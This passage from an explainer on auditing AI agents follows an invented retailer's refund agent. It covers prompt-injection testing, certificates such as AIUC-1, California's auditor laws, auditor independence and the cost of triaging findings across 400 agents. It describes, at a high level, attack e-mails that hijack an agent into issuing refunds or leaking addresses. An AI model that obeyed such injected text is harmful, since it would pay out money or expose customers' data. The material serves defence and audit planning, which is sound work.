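The column of assumptions is the part of the scheme most worth borrowing. The refund agent's auditor can grade each claim separately by listing what she tested and what she took on trust. The claim that no unapproved refund exceeds £200 could get a high grade, because she can read the code, check the proof and try to bypass the limit on the live network. The claim that attack e-mails rarely succeed should get a lower grade, however thoroughly she examined the retailer's code, because it depends heavily on the rented model.

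### What a certificate covers

A buyer of agents is more likely to see a certificate than an assurance level. Three schemes are common, and only AIUC-1 was written specifically for agents. The AI Underwriting Company, which also offers insurance for agents, launched it in 2025.

| Scheme | What assessors examine | How often | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the client chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | A Type 1 report covers one date; a Type 2 report covers a past period, usually several months to a year | An accounting firm |
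| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | A three-year certificate with yearly checks | A certification body |
| AIUC-1 | Controls for agents, plus technical tests of how the agent behaves, including under attack | A yearly certificate, with technical tests at least every quarter | An auditor approved under the scheme |

Suppose the retailer buys an agent from a supplier with a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The accountants may have picked 25 changes to the supplier's software and confirmed that somebody approved each one, which is useful evidence that the supplier controls its changes. But an approved change to the agent's instructions can still make the agent easier to hijack, and the accountants did not have to test the agent with attack e-mails.

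ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar limit. An assessor can confirm that the supplier has a process for identifying risks from its AI and someone responsible for it, but the supplier could follow that process properly and still underestimate prompt injection. Brundage and colleagues observe that conventional security certification is mature and widely used, while assessment of AI-specific risks is far less developed.

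AIUC-1 comes closest to an audit of behaviour, because the agent must be tested. Quarterly tests are frequent for a certification, but perhaps not frequent enough for agents. An agent that changes materially once a month will change about three times between tests. The certificate also doesn't show how the agent behaves with the buyer's tools. A supplier's agent might pass with harmless demonstration tools, and a retailer might then connect it to payment software.

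The company behind AIUC-1 has mixed incentives. It sells insurance, so it loses money if certified agents cause expensive claims, which is a good reason to set demanding tests. But it also owns the certificate and benefits when many companies can earn it. Two of its staff co-wrote the paper in which Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers should play a larger role in paying for audits. Readers should know about this connection, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

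With any of these schemes, the buyer should ask for the full report behind the certificate and check which product, version and features it covers.

### California's rules for auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, they regulate the people who sell audits but don't require developers or deployers to be audited.

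Under AB 1405, nobody in California may offer or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. If the retailer sold to Californians, an audit of whether its agent handles their data as state law requires would probably be covered, but a red-team exercise against the retailer's own refund policy probably wouldn't.

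To register, a firm has to list the laws it audits under, its certifications and its services, and supply an operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. It must keep its reports for at least ten years. It may not audit its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the same subject at the client within the past 12 months. A firm that breaks the rules can lose its registration and face action by the state's attorney general. These conditions should exclude some conflicts of interest, but they apparently don't require a firm to have any experience of finding prompt injections.

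SB 813 is meant to address auditors' skill through a voluntary credential for "independent verification organisations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says it takes effect on 1 January. To avoid duplicated work, the agency must let organisations reuse earlier audits that met similar requirements. According to a summary on Mondaq, these could include SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits, though someone would first have to check them for gaps.

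The law gives companies one reason to commission an audit voluntarily. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The lawyers find the phrase unclear but suggest courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A retailer that relied on this before a court ruled on it would be taking a risk.

Neither credential is available yet. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to set up the register. The order brought some of the original deadlines forward by about a year. For now, buyers have to check an auditor's competence themselves, for example by asking for an earlier report with the client's name removed.

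### What California's expert group recommended

The executive order also directed the agency to consult experts on possible stricter rules: placing auditors inside frontier laboratories, having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers must file, requiring an emergency "kill switch", and widening the list of incidents that developers must report.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. It drew on advice from Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, who between them have worked in technology companies, universities and the federal government. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report. The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check companies against them during training, development and deployment.

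UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that licensed auditors would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. If officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, they could order a shutdown that took effect before court review, though the developer could ask for an injunction. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and the state could revoke the licence of an auditor who lacked independence or expertise.

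None of this is binding. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

### Duties on developers and duties on deployers

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires certain frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which makes it easier to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to outside evaluations, though Brundage and colleagues point out that this depends on finding qualified assessors.

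The Frontier Act, proposed in the US Congress, would add testing requirements to federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has called for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

| Measure | Model developers | Companies that only deploy agents |
|---|---|---|
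| SB 53, in force | Certain frontier developers must have safety frameworks and report incidents | No duty |
| AB 1405 and SB 813, signed | No duty to have an audit | No duty to have an audit |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Signatories need outside evaluations if they can find assessors | Not covered |
| California's November proposals | Baseline standards, compulsory testing and shutdown plans | Mainly aimed at developers |

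The retailer must still obey data protection and consumer law, which apply whether a person or an agent handles the refund. But nothing in the table requires it to find out whether a stranger's e-mail can make its agent pay out money. If it commissions an audit, it will do so out of caution or because insurers or customers press for one.

Duties on developers could still help the retailer's auditor, because she could cite a licensed auditor's conclusion about the rented model. She would probably see only a public summary, since the unredacted findings would go to regulators.

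Compulsory audits would also need enough competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues advise policymakers to monitor auditing capacity when they introduce requirements. If a mandate requires more audits than those auditors can do well, it encourages quick, shallow work. The EU code avoids that problem by excusing developers who can't find an assessor, but this exemption becomes easier to use as auditors become scarcer.

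### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client for her next contract has a reason to be lenient. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told the same outlet that some evaluators are careful about what they say so that companies will invite them again.

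The usual first safeguard is a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and they want a waiting period before anyone who moves between an auditing firm and its client works on the same company again.

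Another safeguard limits the share of a firm's income that can come from one client. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15%. A firm with equally valuable clients needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. A security firm that audits retailers can easily find that many, but there may not be that many frontier developers willing to buy audits, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary.

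Changing who pays would go further. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that funds evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as other possible sources of payment. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if an audit understates the risk. But they have little evidence on how well these arrangements work and don't recommend a particular one.

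Evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident, yet Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Pooled funding wouldn't remove that pressure if each laboratory could still decide which auditors to give access.

One of the November recommendations addresses both. CalMatters reports that the group wants California to consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. This would prevent a developer from choosing a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one. The officials would need to know enough about each auditor to assign the right one, since testing for biological risks and testing for software flaws require different people. They would also become a target for lobbying.

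In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter proposing a different approach, in which several groups would have the same access as a developer's own safety staff and full control over what they publish. If one group softened its findings, another might expose it. Evaluators are scarce, however, and this approach would require more of them for each model.

The group also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. This would widen the price gap between thorough and superficial audits. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $30,000 to a $300,000 audit and $100,000 to a $1 million one. A flat levy on developers would raise money without discouraging longer audits.

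Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, companies tend to do the minimum and may be less willing to accept an assessor's advice about deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan replies that voluntary testing can also be done for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both problems are real, and which is worse probably depends on what counts as compliance. If the law requires only that an audit take place, companies will buy cheap ones, so somebody also has to check the quality of the audits.

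Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen US financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw an audit firm's accreditation if the results were poor. They also want carefully limited legal protection for auditors, who might otherwise refuse the riskiest clients for fear of being sued for far more than their fees.

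The retailer's auditor has a different problem, because the retailer controls her fee and access. A head of customer service who is responsible for the agent and also hires the auditor may prefer a firm that won't delay the launch, so the board or the finance department could hire the auditor instead. The retailer should also avoid a firm that helped build the agent or hopes to sell the repairs.

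### Reading a report on the refund agent

Under AB 1405, a report on a covered audit must include the audit's scope, results with supporting documentation, remedies for any deficiencies, limitations and a signed statement of compliance. It must also cover whether the client followed its own safety standards. Brundage and colleagues would add the assurance level and the reasoning behind each conclusion. They also want the auditor to confirm that a summary is fair if it is all that outsiders receive.

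A report can contain most of these headings and still mislead. Here is an invented one:

> Between 2 and 13 November 2026, we tested the refund agent, which runs on its supplier's latest model. The retailer gave us test accounts, the agent's instructions and its traces. We took 30 attacks from a public collection and e-mailed ten variants of each. None of the 300 e-mails produced a forbidden refund. A simulator stood in for the payment software. The retailer has accepted one high-severity finding about order numbers. We conclude that the agent is secure against prompt injection. This certificate is valid for 12 months.

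A reader can check it against seven points:

| Check | What the auditor wrote | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Latest model" | Which exact versions of the model, instructions and tools did you test, and do they match the live system? |
| Access | Accounts, instructions and traces, but no code | How do you know that every payment passes through the £200 check? |
| Attack effort | Public attacks, sent by e-mail | How long did you spend adapting attacks to this agent? Did you try attachments and delivery notes? |
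| Sample size | 300 e-mails based on 30 attacks | How similar were the ten variants? |
| Untested parts | A simulator replaced the payment software | Who has tested the real software, and when? |
| Open findings | One, which the retailer "accepted" | What could it cost, who accepted it and when will somebody fix it? |
| Expiry | 12 months | Which changes would end the certificate sooner? |

Ten variants of one attack may succeed or fail together, so the upper limit on the success rate could be anywhere from 1% to about 10%. The test therefore supports the retailer's 1% criterion only if the variants succeed or fail independently, and only for public attacks that nobody has adapted to this agent.

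The open finding may matter more than the 300 e-mails. If the order search accepts any order number, a customer could ask about someone else's order and receive that person's address. The auditor could truthfully report no forbidden refunds even if the agent disclosed personal data. "Accepted" means only that somebody at the retailer decided to tolerate the risk, and the customers whose addresses could be disclosed had no say.

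The certificate's 12-month period is hard to defend, because the supplier could replace the model the next day. The certificate should lapse on any material change, or after 12 months if there has been none.

The evidence shows only that, in November 2026, 300 e-mails based on 30 public attacks produced no forbidden refund in a test copy with simulated payments, and that one serious weakness remained open. This is a much narrower conclusion than "secure against prompt injection". An insurer could use it to decide what to ask for next, but would need more information to set a premium.

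## Dividing audit effort among hundreds of agents

A sound report on the refund agent would still leave the retailer with 399 other agents to audit. Auditing all 400 separately would take about 4,000 person-days. Auditing their shared code once and examining only the 100 riskiest agents individually would take about 415. Both totals depend on assumptions, and the least certain is how long people need to deal with what software finds.

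### The cost of auditing every agent

A typical penetration test takes one to two weeks. If auditing one agent takes a similar ten person-days and an auditor works 220 days a year, one pass through 400 agents takes 4,000 person-days, or about 18 auditors working for a year. Four passes a year take about 73 auditors. If each agent changes materially once a month and the retailer re-audits it every time, the retailer needs about 218 auditors.

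Automated code auditing replaces most of this labour with computer time. AGENTLENS, which maps an agent's code and attacks a running copy, averaged 2,396 seconds and 8.8 validated vulnerabilities per agent. At those rates, auditing 400 agents would take about 266 machine-hours, or 11 days on one computer, and produce 3,520 findings. Somebody still has to decide how serious each finding is for the business, whether it duplicates another and who should repair it. Assuming two hours per finding, this triage would take 880 person-days, or about a year for four people, not counting repairs.

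These averages come from five coding agents, and the retailer's agents may differ. The coding agents had at least 38,000 lines of code each, while a company's agent may be a few hundred lines on top of a framework. Even among the five, the number of vulnerabilities found ranged from 6 to 12, which would mean 2,400 to 4,800 for 400 agents. The time also excludes preparing a working test copy of each agent, which would add 400 person-days if each copy took a day. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish how many vulnerabilities their system missed, so the average of 8.8 isn't an estimate of how many an agent contains.

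### Auditing shared code once

Companies often build agents from templates, with each department adding its own instructions, permissions and data to a common program. Suppose the retailer's 400 agents come from 25 templates, or 16 agents per template on average. Auditing only the templates would take about 17 machine-hours and produce about 220 findings. The retailer could then spend most of its auditors' time on the riskiest agents:

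| Work | Assumption | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of template findings | 220 findings at two hours each | 55 |
| Full audits | 20 riskiest agents at ten days each | 200 |
| Short audits | Next 80 agents at two days each | 160 |
| No individual audit | Remaining 300 agents | 0 |
| Total | | 415 |

This amounts to roughly two auditors' work for a year, excluding the inventory, ranking, repairs and retests. In a two-day audit, the auditor could spend one day comparing the agent's permissions with its job and another running a fixed set of attacks, leaving no time to adapt attacks to the agent.

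The saving depends on how the agents use their template. If all 16 run the same shared code, each finding needs only one repair, but if each department copied the template and then edited it, the 220 findings could require 3,520 separate repairs. The auditor should therefore have software compare each agent's running code with its template before relying on the template's audit.

### How long triage takes

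Two hours per finding is a guess, and published figures vary widely. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer at the software company Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report from its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each issue takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer.

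| Triage time per finding | Every agent: 3,520 findings | Templates only: 220 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 220 person-days | 14 person-days |
| Two hours | 880 person-days | 55 person-days |
| One day | 3,520 person-days | 220 person-days |

If each finding took a day to triage, triage for every agent would take nearly as much work as the manual audits it was meant to replace. The template plan's total would rise only from 415 to 580 person-days.

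False reports don't necessarily take less time to review than real ones. The encryption project OpenSSL received just over 400 reports in 12 months, and 43 led to a published CVE. The project says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that proving a flaw can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

AI can do part of the triage. Elastic's system costs about $2 per report, so triaging all 3,520 findings would cost about $7,000. The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes, though a person still makes every final decision. However, Elastic rejects most of the reports it receives. If 70% deserved rejection, a program that rejected everything would agree with the engineers 70% of the time. A retailer would therefore need to know how many real vulnerabilities the system rejects.

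### Have triage and repair become the bottleneck?

In open-source software, they have. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers had asked the company to report more slowly. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this work, which stood as follows on 2 November:

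| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent directly by Anthropic | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about 12% of what they received. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports an earlier analysis by the security company Tuskira, which counted about 25 verified vulnerabilities and 1.5 repairs a day. That analysis covered only about nine weeks, so many maintainers had little time to respond. The November totals suggest that more time has helped only a little.

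One critic, Patrick Garrity of the vulnerability data vendor VulnCheck, counted even fewer fixes. He found 217, along with 1,654 duplicates, in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The article adds that Stenberg analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports on curl and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. These results can be consistent with Anthropic's 94% validity rate, which includes real bugs that maintainers decline to fix, for example because exploiting them requires an attack the project doesn't try to prevent. An agent's owner may likewise decline to fix a real flaw that an auditing tool reports.

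Bug bounty programmes have restricted what they accept. Google stopped taking submissions to its open-source programme on 1 October and will reassess in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reports that GitHub now requires a working demonstration of the flaw. It also quotes a complaint from Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, that different people keep finding the same bugs with the same tools. Maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern, according to a Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

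Filtering findings before they reach the people who make repairs can spare them work, although somebody else has to do the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

The retailer has an advantage over volunteer maintainers because it can assign its own staff to repair its own code. Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributes the speed largely to the customers fixing their own code. Without the number of customers, we can't tell from this how fast one company can work. Stenberg finds that a confirmed flaw is usually quick to repair, so triage may remain the slower step for a company with good engineers. If a flaw is in an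 open-source framework, the retailer may have to wait for the framework's maintainers to fix it and meanwhile block the attack with a limit outside the model.

Tuskira suggests ranking findings by four questions: whether the vulnerable code runs in the live system, who can reach it, whether anyone is exploiting it, and whether an existing control blocks it. A flaw that lets any customer extract addresses needs an emergency repair. The retailer can schedule or defer the repair of a flaw that only an administrator can reach, as long as someone records the reason.

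### Ranking the agents

The retailer can choose the 20 agents for full audits and the 80 for short ones by scoring every agent from 1 to 3 on reach, reversibility and exposure. Reach is what the agent can read or change, reversibility is how easily staff can undo its actions, and exposure is who can write text that the agent reads.

| Score | Reach | Reversibility | Exposure to untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
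| 1 | One team's internal data | Staff can undo everything | Authorised staff only |
| 2 | One department's records | Staff can undo actions at some cost, or a person approves them first | Known outsiders, such as suppliers |
| 3 | All customers' data, payments or company-wide systems | Some actions are permanent | Anyone |

Multiplying the three scores gives a first ranking. The other three agents in this example are also invented.

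| Agent | Reach | Reversibility | Exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Invoice agent that reads suppliers' files and drafts payments for approval | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Clean-up agent that deletes old files from company servers on staff instructions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Agent that summarises a department's sales for its managers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The product only puts agents in order, so a score of 12 doesn't mean six times the risk of a score of 2. It also needs three rules to correct its weak points:

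- An agent that scores 3 for both reach and reversibility always gets at least a short audit. The clean-up agent could delete the wrong files without any attacker.
- An agent takes the highest exposure score of any agent whose output it reads. Otherwise, an attacker's text could reach a supposedly sheltered agent through the refund agent.
- The reach score comes from the permissions recorded during scoping, not from the owner's description.

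The retailer also has to choose between a few long audits and many short ones. Noumi and colleagues treat a similar choice, between an expensive model and a cheap one, as a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to get the most value from a limited budget. The usual approach is to rank options by value per unit of budget. If a ten-day audit would prevent an expected £50,000 of losses, it is worth £5,000 a day. A two-day audit that would prevent £16,000 is worth £8,000 a day and should come first. Such estimates are rough, but they help the retailer avoid spending a ninth and tenth day on one agent while a similar agent gets none.

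### What the plan leaves unexamined

Under the plan, auditors don't individually examine 300 agents, three-quarters of the total. An audit of their template doesn't cover the permissions, instructions and data that each department added. Two agents with identical code can behave differently if one has a vaguer refund policy, and one can do more damage than the other if it has access to payroll. The plan also omits most links between agents and relies on the rented model without checking it.

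Software can easily list the permissions of all 16 agents built from the same template and flag any that differ. If 15 can only read orders and one can also change them, a person should find out why. Differences in behaviour are harder to detect without running each agent.

The template audits will miss flaws too. If AGENTLENS found 75% of the flaws in the templates, as it did in OpenClaw, about 73 flaws would remain undiscovered in addition to the 220 it found, each present in 16 agents on average.

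Auditors in other fields also have to leave most items unexamined. Financial auditors commonly check every transaction above a certain value and sample the rest. In monetary-unit sampling, they treat each pound as a separate item, which makes a £10,000 invoice 100 times as likely to be picked as a £100 invoice. Food hygiene inspectors in the UK visit the riskiest businesses about every six months and the safest every two years or less often. When a company has many similar sites, certification bodies often visit only the square root of the total, such as 20 sites out of 400, and pick some of them at random.

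Monetary-unit sampling is unlikely to pick a £10,000 debt that someone recorded as £100. Similarly, an agent whose owner forgot to list a permission gets a low risk score and no audit. The retailer should therefore examine a random sample of the 300 low-ranked agents, without warning their owners.

A sample of 30, at two days each, would take 60 person-days and raise the total to 475. If none of the 30 had a serious problem, the retailer could be 95% confident that no more than about 27 of the 300 had one, assuming a two-day audit would detect any serious problem. Finding even one would show that the ranking misses dangerous agents, and the retailer should then rescore the others before choosing more audits.

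### Shared code and shared failures

Reusing one audit for 16 agents saves work only because the agents are alike, and their likeness also means that one missed flaw can affect all of them. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that the audit missed. On average, 20 of the 400 agents would be affected, wherever such flaws arise, but the spread around that average differs greatly:

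| Where the flaws arise | Chance that no agent is affected | Chance that at least 32 agents are affected |
|---|---|---|
| In each agent independently | Practically zero | Under 1% |
| In the 25 templates | 28% | 36% |
| In one model that all the agents use | 95% | 5%, and then all 400 are affected |

A company that could survive 20 separate incidents might not survive 400 at once, so the average isn't enough to judge the plan.

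Evidence from ordinary software supports the objection. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, ran an AI system on 3,915 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports that the system found 1,280 flaws in shared packages and 4,141 cases in which another program's code reached a flawed package. In 2,776 of those cases, the system triggered the flaw from the other program. Outsiders can't check the company's figures because it has not named the affected projects. The figures suggest that shared flaws spread widely, though the researchers did not demonstrate an attack in the remaining third of the cases. An agent may likewise be unaffected by a flaw in its template if it lacks the permission an attack needs.

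The same figures also support auditing shared parts first. Repairing one package can protect several programs, and repairing a template can protect 16 agents. Separate code for every agent would avoid the shared failure but bring back the 3,520 findings. It is better to keep the shared parts and examine them more thoroughly than their number alone would justify. Similarly, aviation regulators examine an aircraft's design once, in great detail, before approving it, and then require each aircraft to conform to it. They can also ground every aircraft of one design, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The retailer needs a similar way to switch off all the agents on a template at once.

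A second audit of the templates should use a different model. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains that different models each find a different share of the bugs in the same code, and recommends using one model to find flaws and another to check them. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, covers a vendor's comparison in which AI security tools agreed on very little. The tools may find different real flaws or raise different false alarms, so a second tool also adds triage. Triaging even another 220 findings with no overlap would take 55 person-days, about as long as five or six full audits of single agents.

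Auditing templates can't protect against a weakness in the model the agents share. The retailer could run some agents on another developer's model, but prompt injections often work on several models. Limits in the payment software offer better protection, provided the limits themselves aren't flawed. The agents also share the program that enforces the £200 limit, so it deserves the most careful audit.

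### Changes that trigger a retest

The plan is out of date as soon as the agents change. Software can compare each agent's components with the audited versions every night, including the tool descriptions that outside suppliers provide. The type of change then determines the retest:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New tool, wider permission or new source of outside text | Score the agent again and audit the new attack paths before release |
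| New model version | Run fixed attacks and ordinary tasks on the 100 riskiest agents and at least one agent per template |
| New template code or add-on | Scan the code and replay earlier successful attacks on the template's riskiest agent |
| Reworded instructions or tool descriptions | Run fixed attacks and ordinary tasks on that agent |
| New payment limit or other fixed check | Test the check directly, with the model switched off |
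| Incident or newly published flaw | Search all 400 agents for the same component |
| No known change | Repeat the audit after a set period, such as three months for the top 20 and a year for the next 80 |

Automatic test results are a better guide to a change's effect than the size of the edit. A person should investigate if an attack that used to fail now succeeds, if the agent completes fewer ordinary tasks, or if it makes a kind of tool call it has never made.

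One material change per agent per month means 4,800 changes a year. If one in 20 needs two days of a person's time, retests take 480 person-days, more than the original plan. If one in five does, they take 1,920. Model updates add to this because each one affects every agent at once. Reviewing the results for the top 100 agents, at half a day each, adds 50 person-days per update.

The retailer can reduce the number of retests by controlling how agents change. It can keep agents on the same model version for as long as the developer allows and test the replacement before switching. It can also release changes to each template once a month instead of letting departments edit their agents separately. If every change went through the 25 templates, the retailer would test 300 releases a year instead of 4,800 separate changes. However, a mistake in one release would reach about 16 agents on the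 same day.
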